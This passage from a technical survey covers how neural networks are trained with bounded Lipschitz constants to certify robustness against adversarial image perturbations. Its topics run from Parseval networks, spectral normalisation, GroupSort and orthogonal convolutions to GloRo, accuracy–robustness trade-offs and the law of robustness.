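The algorithms that bound the constant of a finished network are either slow or loose, and even the exact constant gives small certified radii if training has made it large. From 2017, researchers tried to control the constant during training instead. This is simple in principle because, by the composition rule, if every layer has a constant of at most 1, the whole network does too. The certified radius is then the margin divided by √2. A designer who wants a constant of 10 can multiply the network's output by 10.

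Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 does not restrict where the decision boundary can lie, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves the boundary in place. However, the margin can then be at most √2 times the distance to the boundary. Training therefore has to keep the constant down while producing margins close to this maximum. The first methods were much better at keeping the constant down than at producing such margins.

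### Parseval networks

A square matrix W preserves Euclidean length exactly when WᵀW = I, which means that all its singular values are 1. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse and colleagues pushed each weight matrix towards this condition with the penalty

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Minimising the penalty fully after every training step would have taken too long, so they took a single gradient step on it:

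W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This step changes each singular value σ to (1 + β)σ − βσ³, which moves it toward 1. The change is small because β was 0.0003 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.8001, and the next ordinary training step may move it away from 1 again.

The weight matrices are therefore only approximately orthogonal. Cisse and colleagues found singular values tightly concentrated around 1 in their CIFAR-10 networks. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) noted that the matrices can be far from orthogonal when the training gradients are large compared with the correction, and observed this on MNIST.

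Convolutions and residual blocks needed extra rules. A one-dimensional convolution with a window of width w reads each input value up to w times, which can multiply the signal's squared length by w. Cisse and colleagues therefore divided the output by √w, which is safe but often shrinks the signal more than necessary. In residual blocks, they replaced the sum of the two branches with a weighted average, so two branches that each have a constant of 1 give a block with a constant of at most 1 instead of 2.

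Cisse and colleagues tested Parseval networks with the fast gradient sign method. Against perturbations of about 1% of the image's norm, Parseval training raised the accuracy of a wide residual network from 76.6% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.6% to 55.4% on CIFAR-100. It also raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95.6% to 96.3%. At about 2.2% of the image's norm, the Parseval network scored 69.1% on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary network with adversarial training scored 84.9%. Cisse and colleagues reported no certified radii, and accuracy under a single-step attack is weak evidence of robustness.

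### Spectral normalisation

Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm is a more direct way to limit its constant to 1. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced this for a pair of networks, one that generates images and a second that learns to tell them from real ones. Limiting the second network's constant makes training more stable.

The method estimates the spectral norm with power iteration. It keeps a vector u for each layer and does the following at every training step.

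1. Set v to Wᵀu, rescaled to length 1.
2. Set u to Wv, rescaled to length 1.
3. Compute σ = uᵀWv, and use W/σ in place of W.

The diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 has spectral norm 2. Starting from a u with equal entries, the estimate is 1.84 after one round and 1.99 after two. One round per training step is usually enough, because W changes little between steps and each step starts from the last step's u. The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so a certificate needs a more careful calculation.

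Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, extended the method to convolutions with any stride and padding and combined it with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet's accuracy on test images attacked with perturbations of ℓ2 size 2.44 rose by 9 percentage points for a single-step attack and 11 for a multi-step one. These gains are empirical, and the paper does not certify individual predictions.

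Spectral normalisation controls only the largest singular value. If a matrix has singular values 2 and 0.2, dividing it by 2 leaves 1 and 0.1, so the layer shrinks the second direction tenfold. Several such layers in a row can shrink most directions, and the margins along with them, to almost nothing.

### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues built the certificate into the training loss. The user chooses a radius c. At each training step, the algorithm estimates the product bound L, adds √2 · c · L to every score except that of the correct class, and computes the usual loss.

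Suppose L = 2 and c = 0.5, so the addition to the rival's score is 1.41. An image that scores 5 for the correct class and 3 for its rival is then treated as scoring 5 and 4.41. If the original margin had been below 1.41, the image would have counted as misclassified. Training can correct this by increasing the margin or reducing L. If c is very large, the network does best by giving every image the same scores, so c sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

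The extra computation is about the same as adding one image to each training batch, because power iteration on a convolution only requires running one more input through it. Tsuzuku and colleagues' bound also includes batch normalisation, which Parseval training had left out. Batch normalisation rescales each channel by a learned factor, so it can undo a limit on the weights before it.

On the small network for 28 × 28-pixel images, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 with ordinary training to 1.02 with Lipschitz-margin training. The new radius was larger than the median distance at which an attack fooled the ordinary network, 0.97. Most of the improvement came from a tighter bound. The computed bound was about 40 times the steepest slope a search could find in the ordinary network, and 1.4 times after Lipschitz-margin training.

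Lipschitz-margin training gave a weaker guarantee in ℓ∞. Kolter and Wong had used a much slower method to certify the same network against changes of 0.1 for more than 94% of images. A change of 0.1 is nearly three times the median size that Lipschitz-margin training certified.

Tsuzuku and colleagues then trained a 16-layer wide residual network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The median certified radius on the test images was above 0.029. Replacing some layers and setting c to 0.1 raised the median above 0.08 but lowered accuracy to 86%. As far as Tsuzuku and colleagues knew, these were the best certificates for a network of that size in 2018.

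They compared the first SVHN network with three others under the Carlini–Wagner attack. One of the three used spectral norm regularisation, which penalises large spectral norms instead of dividing by them. The table gives accuracy in per cent for perturbations of increasing ℓ2 size.

| Perturbation | Lipschitz-margin | Spectral norm regularisation | Parseval | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
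| None | 96.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| 0.2 | 86.9 | 73.7 | 71.4 | 72.4 |
| 0.5 | 55.1 | 20.4 | 17.9 | 21.0 |
| 1.0 | 17.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Against this stronger attack, Parseval training was no better than ordinary weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues say their method did better because it enlarges the margins and stops batch normalisation from cancelling the limits on the weights.

### How ReLU networks lose gradient

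Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, penalised the product bound of ReLU networks on MNIST and found that the certificates soon stopped improving. A stronger penalty reduced accuracy, and adding layers helped little. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on the test images, which suggested that the networks could not represent a better function.

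Huster and colleagues proved that if images of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies them all correctly and certifies each one up to a radius of c/2. For 95% of MNIST images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.06 away in ℓ2, so a radius of about 2 is possible in principle. They expected the function in their proof to do badly on new images, but its existence shows that a small constant does not by itself rule out large certificates.

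They traced the problem to functions as simple as the absolute value. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The true constant is 1, but the product bound is 2 in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. In ℓ∞, the first layer has a constant of 1 and the second a constant of 2. In ℓ2, each layer has a constant of √2.

Huster and colleagues proved that, for ℓ∞, every ReLU network that computes |x| has a product bound of at least 2, whatever its weights or number of layers. For a function of one variable, they add the sizes of all the changes in its slope to the absolute slopes at the two ends. A straight line with slope s has a total of 2|s|. A ReLU never increases the total, and the total of a weighted sum of functions is at most the sum of their totals, weighted by the absolute values of the weights. Applying these facts layer by layer shows that a network with product bound k has a total of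 at most 2k. The slope of |x| changes by 2 and has an absolute value of 1 at each end, so its total is 4 and k must be at least 2.

The gap between the product bound and the true constant widens with each added corner. A zigzag with ten corners and slopes of +1 and −1 has a total of 22, so its product bound is at least 11, but its true constant is still 1.

Huster and colleagues add that the limit carries over to ℓ2 because a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its largest row sum, but this inequality fails for some matrices. For example, a single column with entries 1 and 1 has a spectral norm of √2 and a largest row sum of 1.

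Anil and colleagues proved a separate result for ℓ2 about networks with one output, whose weight matrices all have a spectral norm of at most 1 and whose activations all act on one coordinate at a time, never decrease and have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Such a network is linear if the gradient of its output has length 1 at almost every input.

The proof follows the gradient backwards from the output to the input. A matrix with a spectral norm of at most 1 cannot lengthen the gradient, and a ReLU unit that is off sets its entry of the gradient to zero. For the gradient to reach the input with length 1, no layer may shorten it, so every unit that affects the output must be on at almost every input. A ReLU network whose units are always on is linear, so a nonlinear one with these weight limits must shorten the gradient at some inputs. Researchers call this gradient attenuation.

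A score whose gradient is too small certifies a smaller radius. In a two-class problem where the sign of a single score F decides the class, a Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies a radius of |F(x)|. Brau and colleagues explain that the true distance to the boundary has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, so a score with a smaller gradient underestimates it. For example, if the positive class is all numbers with |x| above 1, the absolute value of the score |x| − 1 is the exact distance to the nearer boundary point. With the ReLU network above and its product bound of 2, the certified radius is only half that distance.

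Anil and colleagues also saw the effect on MNIST, where they trained networks with orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The steepest slope of the ReLU networks on the training images was closer to 8. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were active for every image, so they acted as linear units.

### GroupSort

Anil and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, which splits a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and outputs the larger value of each pair, then the smaller.

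A ReLU turns the pair (3, −2) into (3, 0) and loses the second number. MaxMin sorts the pair with the larger number first, so it leaves (3, −2) unchanged and turns (−2, 3) into (3, −2). Only the order can change, so the vector keeps its length. MaxMin's Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a gradient without shortening it.

MaxMin is still nonlinear, because it swaps the two numbers only when the second is larger. This folds the plane along the diagonal where they are equal. For example, the points (1, 4) and (5, 2) are 4.47 apart, but MaxMin maps them to (4, 1) and (5, 2), which are 1.41 apart. It never moves two points further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

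Two MaxMin units are enough to represent the absolute value with a product bound of 1:

1. Multiply x by 1/√2 and by −1/√2. For x = −3 this gives (−2.12, 2.12).
2. Sort the pair, larger number first, to get (2.12, −2.12).
3. Multiply the first number by 1/√2 and the second by −1/√2, and add the results. The output is 3.

Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, so the bound equals the true constant. If a ReLU replaced the sort, the output would be x/2, because its magnitude would be |x|/√2 times 1/√2 and its sign would match that of x.

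To measure how much this helps, Anil and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks to approximate cones with a slope of 1 in many dimensions. A perfect fit scores 1. With 128 inputs and a depth of 3, ReLU networks scored 0.51, MaxMin networks 0.87, and networks that sorted each whole layer 1.00. With 512 inputs, the scores were 0.46, 0.72 and 1.00. However, the networks that sorted whole layers were often harder to train.

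On MNIST, MaxMin networks with ℓ∞ limits also had better accuracy and larger margins than ReLU networks. The paper gives M > Kε/2 as the condition for robustness at radius ε, where M is the margin and K is the Lipschitz constant. Each score can change by up to Kε, so the condition should be M > 2Kε. Any certified accuracy computed from the printed condition would be too high.

### What 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate

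Ordinary approximation theorems may rely on very large weights, so they do not show whether a network with bounded layers can represent every function with the same bound. Huster and colleagues had called for "universal Lipschitz networks", which could represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant and have a tight bound. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks come close to this goal.

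Their theorem concerns networks with one output and MaxMin activations. Each row of the first weight matrix has a dual norm of at most 1, and the absolute values of the entries in each row of every later matrix add up to at most 1. For any 1-Lipschitz function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, with distances measured in ℓp, and any error ε > 0, some network of this kind stays within ε of f at every point of the set.

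The proof needs two facts. First, a single linear layer can match any two target values at any two inputs, as long as the values differ by no more than the distance between the inputs. Second, if two networks belong to the class, so do their maximum and minimum, because a larger network can run both side by side and sort the two outputs. A version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation, then shows that the class can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

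The inputs can be measured in ℓ2, but the later matrices have row-sum limits instead of spectral norm limits. The side-by-side construction can break a spectral norm limit, since stacking two matrices with spectral norm 1 can give one with spectral norm √2. Anil and colleagues therefore left open whether GroupSort networks with a spectral norm limit on every layer are also universal, though they had found no function that such networks failed to approximate in practice. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) likewise combines Euclidean distance between inputs with a mixed norm, which bounds the largest output coordinate.

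*Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (2026) notes that much of the work on how large a ReLU network must be to approximate a function ignores the network's Lipschitz constant. The GroupSort networks it analyses approximate functions efficiently and have a Lipschitz bound that follows from norm limits on each layer.

ReLU networks can recover the approximation property if they have residual connections. Brau and colleagues report that Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved this in 2025. Their 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded set. A simple residual block shows why the earlier obstacle disappears:

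x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|.

Where the ReLU is off, the gradient still passes through the direct connection, and the block's slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The addition rule would give this block a constant of 3, so designers have to prove the bound of 1 for the block as a whole.

Most of these theorems cover networks with a single output, whereas a classifier has one output per class. Anil and colleagues extended theirs to several outputs for ℓ∞ distances, but Brau and colleagues describe the general case as unknown.

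### Orthogonal layers for dense matrices

A norm-preserving activation helps only if the linear layers also preserve the gradient's norm. Anil and colleagues proved that if a network with spectral norm limits has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, all the singular values of its weight matrices can be set to 1 without changing the function. Designers can therefore restrict their search to orthogonal layers.

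Anil and colleagues used 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate a distance between real and generated MNIST digits. Any such network gives a lower bound on this distance, so a higher estimate is better. MaxMin networks reached 1.36 with spectral normalisation and 2.16 with orthogonal weights, compared with 0.95 and 1.40 for ReLU networks.

The usual approach is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it into an orthogonal matrix before each use. The conversion must be differentiable so that training can backpropagate through it. After training, the user can usually store the converted matrix and run the network at normal speed.

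**Björck iteration.** Björck and Bowie published this algorithm in 1971. It starts from A₀ = θ, rescaled so that no singular value exceeds 1, and repeats

A_{k+1} = A_k · (I + ½(I − A_kᵀA_k)).

Each round changes a singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999 over four rounds. This is the Parseval step with β = 0.5 instead of 0.0003, but the Parseval step adjusts the weights after each update, while here the network computes its output with the corrected matrix. About 15 rounds usually give a close approximation, but that takes too much computation in wide layers. Anil and colleagues used two or three rounds for most of training and 15 or more at the end.

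**The Cayley transform.** Let A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that Aᵀ = −A. The Cayley transform is

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists. If (I + A)x = 0, then xᵀx + xᵀAx = 0. The second term is zero for any skew-symmetric matrix, so x has length zero. To show that Q is orthogonal, transpose it and use Aᵀ = −A:

Qᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A).

Therefore

QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

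The two middle factors multiply to I − A² in either order, so they can be swapped. Each then cancels with the inverse next to it, leaving QᵀQ = I. The layer needs no iteration, but it has to invert a matrix. As Luo and colleagues point out, the transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue. In the plane, for example, it cannot produce a half-turn, though it can approach one.

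**The exponential.** The same skew-symmetric A also gives an orthogonal matrix through the series

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

When A is skew-symmetric, the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. The exponential can produce every rotation, including the half-turn, which the Cayley transform cannot produce. A computer has to truncate the exponential's power series, so the computed matrix is only approximately orthogonal.

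### Orthogonal convolutions

The full matrix of a convolution is much larger than its kernel, the small set of weights that it applies across the image. With 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image, the matrix is 65,536 × 65,536, or about 4.3 billion entries. Orthogonalising it directly would take too much computation, and the result would generally no longer be a convolution with a small kernel.

Orthogonalising only the kernel does not solve the problem. Consider a one-dimensional convolution that replaces each value with

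(x_t + x_{t+1})/√2.

Written as a matrix with one row, the kernel has a single singular value of 1. But the convolution multiplies a constant signal by √2, exceeding the limit of 1, because neighbouring windows overlap. It also turns a signal that alternates between +1 and −1 into zero.

**BCOP.** Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation, which Li, Haque and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds a larger orthogonal convolution from small ones. One building block uses a projection matrix P, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace and removes the rest. The output at position t is

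y_t = P x_t + (I − P) x_{t+1}.

The two terms are perpendicular, so the squared length of y_t is ‖P x_t‖² + ‖(I − P)x_{t+1}‖². In the sum over all positions, with wrap-around at the edge, each x_t contributes ‖P x_t‖² + ‖(I − P)x_t‖², which equals ‖x_t‖², so the block preserves length. Each such block, applied horizontally or vertically, widens the kernel by one position. A k × k kernel takes 2k − 1 small matrices, which BCOP orthogonalises by Björck iteration. A 3 × 3 kernel takes five, one that mixes the channels at each position and four that define projections. The finished layer runs as a standard convolution with a kernel that the user can store.

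In 2021, Singla and Feizi introduced skew orthogonal convolutions, which apply the matrix exponential to convolutions. They subtract the kernel's transposed counterpart from the kernel, which makes the convolution's full matrix skew-symmetric, and then compute the exponential's series by applying the convolution repeatedly to the input. Brau and colleagues note that the series must be computed for every input, even after training, so using more terms makes each prediction slower.

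The Fourier transform, which Szegedy and colleagues used to bound AlexNet's layers, also makes it easier to check whether a convolution preserves length. For a convolution that wraps round at the edges, with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image, it turns the convolution's enormous matrix into 1,024 complex matrices of size 64 × 64, with about 4.2 million entries in total. The transform itself preserves length if scaled suitably, so the convolution preserves length exactly when each of these small matrices does.

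In 2021, Trockman and Kolter used this to apply the Cayley transform to convolutions. The layer works as follows.

1. Transform the input and the kernel to frequencies.
2. Apply the Cayley transform to the kernel's matrix at each frequency.
3. Multiply each resulting matrix by the input's channel values at that frequency.
4. Transform the result back to an image.

The conversion generally spreads the kernel over the whole image, so the layer multiplies in frequency space instead of applying a standard convolution. For every prediction, the layer must apply a Fourier transform and then its inverse, although the user can store the converted matrices and reuse them.

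### GloRo

Even with orthogonal layers, a network can have tiny certified radii, because ordinary training may leave the margins small. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson addressed this in 2021 with GloRo, short for globally robust networks. They add an extra class, written ⊥, which stands for "not certified". As Brau and colleagues give it, the score of this class is

F_⊥(x) = max over j ≠ y of F_j(x) + √2 · L · ε,

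where y is the class with the highest ordinary score, L is the bound on the network's constant and ε is the radius that the user wants to certify.

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives three classes scores of 4, 2.5 and 1. For ε = 0.5, the extra score is 2.5 + 0.5√2, or about 3.21. The first class still scores highest, so the prediction is certified. For ε = 1.5, the extra score is about 4.62, which is higher than 4, so the network returns ⊥. The certified radius is (4 − 2.5)/√2, or about 1.06, the ε at which the extra score reaches 4.

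In general, the predicted class beats ⊥ exactly when

F_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of F_j(x) > √2 · L · ε,

and this is the condition for a certified radius larger than ε. The extended classifier therefore gives the correct label exactly when the original prediction is both correct and certified at ε. Its ordinary accuracy equals the original network's certified robust accuracy.

With the extra class ⊥, a network can be trained for certified robust accuracy using the standard cross-entropy loss over all the classes. In the example with ε = 0.5, when the first class is correct, the loss is 0.24 without ⊥ and 0.55 with it, so training still pushes the margin up even though the prediction is already right. Since L depends on the weights, training can also reduce the loss by lowering L. But cross-entropy is only a smooth substitute for counting errors, so the lowest loss may not give the highest certified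 accuracy.

Lipschitz-margin training also uses √2 · L · ε, but it adds this quantity to the scores of all the wrong classes, so it needs the correct label. GloRo needs the scores but not the label, so its extra class still works after training. The user can then reject any prediction that lacks a certificate at ε, provided that the program computes L correctly. The original GloRo code did not always do so.

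## What a small constant costs in accuracy and size, from 2018

Networks trained to be robust usually classify unperturbed images less accurately than ordinary networks do. From 2018, researchers disagreed about whether this drop in accuracy is unavoidable or a weakness of the training methods. Theorists separately studied how many parameters a network needs to fit its training data smoothly.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

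In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

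A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, this average is centered three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The averaging classifier's accuracy then falls below 1%. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 is too small to flip the sign of a feature of size 1.

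Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p),

which is 19δ here. An accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%. To see why, consider inputs of class +1 after the attack. In 95% of cases, they have x₁ = +1 and weak features typical of class −1. Unattacked inputs of class −1 look the same in the 5% of cases where x₁ is wrong. No classifier can tell these two groups apart, so getting the attacked inputs right means getting the unattacked ones wrong, and the attacked group is 19 times as large.

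More training data cannot remove this conflict, because it comes from the data distribution. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, but lowered it on the full datasets. They suggested that this drop in accuracy might be inevitable.

### How far apart the classes are

The constructed task has overlapping classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes in common image datasets also overlap. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label.

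| Dataset | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual perturbation ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, which were duplicates with different labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet classes, also had a few such images. Two images of different classes have to be more than 2ε apart for the ε-balls around them not to overlap. Every dataset meets this condition, though SVHN only by a factor of 1.5.

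If the classes are at least 2r apart, a simple formula gives a classifier that is accurate and robust. For each class i, let

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest point of class i) / r,

and predict the class with the smallest value. Each f_i has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, because a distance cannot change faster than the point moves. At an input of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. After a move of less than r, f_y is still below 1 and the others are above 1, so the prediction stays correct. Huster and colleagues had used the same kind of separation to show that large certificates are possible on MNIST in principle.

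Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to these image tasks. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap because of the noise in x₁ and the unlimited range of the normal distributions. Their theorem also requires an attack that can cover the distance between the two means, whereas the usual attacks on images are much smaller than the distance between classes.

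This counters the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these datasets, but it does not provide a usable classifier. The formula requires the distance to every possible image of each class, and a designer has only a finite sample. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, and Yang and colleagues acknowledged that rare images outside them could lie closer together.

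### Why training does not find such a classifier

Yang and colleagues then trained networks with several methods and found that the robust ones generalised badly. On CIFAR-10, a network trained adversarially reached 99.8% accuracy on the training images and 83.5% on the test images. Under a ten-step attack with ε = 0.031, its accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images, so it was much less robust around new images than around those it had seen. An ordinary network's test accuracy fell from 93.8% to zero under the same attack.

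Dropout narrowed the gap on SVHN when Yang and colleagues added it to TRADES, a training method that rewards stable predictions around each image. Test accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout had a test accuracy of 96.7%, so the robust network was still 2.6 percentage points less accurate. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped TRADES but slightly lowered accuracy under attack for adversarial training.

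*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which mostly uses 1-Lipschitz classifiers, also attributes the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise. If that is right, requiring robustness lowers accuracy when the training set is fixed, even if a perfect robust classifier exists.

### The role of the loss function

The loss function explains part of the accuracy that 1-Lipschitz networks lose. In principle, such a network can have the same decision boundary as an ordinary one, because rescaling the scores does not move the boundary. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, tested how complicated a boundary these networks can learn in practice. They trained one to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only memorise.

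They argued that 1-Lipschitz networks seem weak because researchers train them with the default cross-entropy loss. For two classes with labels ±1 and a single score f, this loss is

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))),

where the temperature τ is usually 1. An ordinary network can make up for any τ by enlarging its scores. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot, because its score is at most the distance to the decision boundary.

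Suppose one image is classified correctly with a margin of 0.5 and another is misclassified with a margin of −0.1. With τ = 1, increasing the misclassified image's margin lowers the loss only 1.4 times as fast as increasing the other's. Training therefore acts almost as strongly to enlarge margins that are already positive as to correct mistakes. With τ = 20, the ratio is about 19,000, and training concentrates on the mistakes.

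Lowering τ therefore favours large margins over accuracy. Béthune and colleagues described the two extremes. Among the classifiers with the highest possible accuracy, the one with the largest certificates uses the signed distance to the best decision boundary as its score. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average of y · f(x), which counts the certificate of a misclassified image as negative. The resulting classifier can do little better than guessing, even when the classes do not overlap. With a tuned loss, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

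With no limit on the Lipschitz constant, cross-entropy has no best solution on separable data, because larger scores always reduce the loss. In an MNIST experiment by Béthune and colleagues, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

They also proved that, for 1-Lipschitz functions, the training loss approaches the test loss as the training set grows, whatever the size of the network. This guarantee is weak for images. The VC dimension of a class of functions, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, is one measure of how much data it may need. For 28 × 28-pixel images with values between 0 and 1, and a required margin of 1, the VC dimension of their class exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰.

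### Choosing the constant during training

Multiplying a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by L has the same effect on the loss as multiplying the temperature τ by L. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to choose L automatically, with calibration as the criterion. In a calibrated network, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

A standard way to calibrate a finished network is to divide its scores by a number T, chosen on held-out images. Like any rescaling of the scores, this leaves the certified radius unchanged. LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) instead computes T after each pass through the training data and updates the network's constant:

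L ← L/T.

The constant falls if the network is overconfident (T above 1) and rises if it is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final constants within 3% of each other.

The table compares LiST with networks trained at a fixed L on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages, and distances are ℓ2. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Constant | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy at 0.14 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 | Calibration error |
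|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 13.5 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 | 1.6 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 | 5.5 |
| LiST (about 35) | 86.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 0.8 |
| LiST with offset | 76.9 | 63.1 | 53.0 | 1.2 |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improved both accuracy and certified robust accuracy. Above 4, accuracy rose slowly while certified robust accuracy fell sharply. At L = 128, the network could be certified on almost no images at a radius of 0.14, yet it withstood strong attacks at a radius of 0.5 on a third of the test images. The certificates therefore probably greatly understated its robustness.

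The last row uses an offset of 3, which is subtracted from the correct class's score during training to enforce a larger margin. Without this offset, calibration does not select the most robust network. Chiron and colleagues also note that the final constant depends on the architecture, the data augmentation and the optimiser. The constant fell from 35 to 5 when they used 1,000 training images instead of 50,000. An ordinary network of similar design reached 93.0% accuracy, over six points more than LiST, but only 0.3% under attack.

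### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Solving n equations generally takes n unknowns, so about n parameters should be enough to fit n training examples. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved under three assumptions that fitting the examples smoothly can take about d times as many parameters, where d is the number of inputs to the network.

- The model has p parameters of limited size, and its output changes smoothly with them.
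- The labels contain noise. Even someone who knew the whole distribution would have an average squared error of σ² > 0 when predicting them.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every Lipschitz function of the input stays close to its average.

In the third assumption, a function with Lipschitz constant L has to satisfy

P(|f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−dt² / (2cL²)),

where c is a constant that does not grow with d. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 have this property, as do Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d per coordinate, whose length is also about 1. For d = 3,072, L = 1 and c = 1, the chance that f differs from its average by 0.1 or more is below one in a million.

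Under these assumptions, any function in the model class whose average squared training error is at most σ² − ε has, with high probability, a Lipschitz constant of at least about

(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors.

The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. The function's average is at least 1 away from one of these two values. By isoperimetry, the function reaches that value at a random input with probability only about exp(−d/L²), leaving out constants. Around half of the n examples have that label, so the chance of fitting them all is about exp(−nd/L²). Among N functions, the chance that any fits is at most N times as large. A model with p parameters behaves roughly like a finite set of functions with log N ≈ p, because rounding each parameter slightly hardly changes the output. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless L² is at least about nd/p.

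A dataset the size of CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training points in d = 3,072 dimensions. If the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and have random labels of ±1, a model with a million parameters needs a constant of about √154 ≈ 12 to fit them. A score of 1 would then certify a radius of only 1/12 ≈ 0.08. To bring the constant down to about 1, the model needs nd ≈ 150 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke showed that this number is nearly enough, since a sum of smooth bumps, one at each training point, fits the labels with n(d + 1) parameters. If the points lay on a sphere of radius 30 instead, the constant would be 30 times smaller and the certified radius 30 times larger.

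These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives an explicit version with a factor of 1/512. In the example, this version's lower bound is 0.024 or less, far below 12, so the law describes how the Lipschitz constant grows but does not give a useful number for a particular network.

Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to real images in a passage they called highly speculative. They assumed that MNIST has an effective dimension of 15 to 150, because its images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The law then predicts that a robust model needs 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust accuracy had risen sharply at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters and kept improving up to 3 × 10⁶. But those experiments measured ℓ∞ robustness on test images, whereas the theorem concerns the ℓ2 Lipschitz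 constant of a function that fits its training data. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹.

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* that the law gives only a lower bound on the constant, so a larger network is not necessarily smoother. Peter cites work on random-feature models that are not robust at any size. The law also does not apply if training stops before the network's error falls below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that early stopping might avoid the need for a large model.

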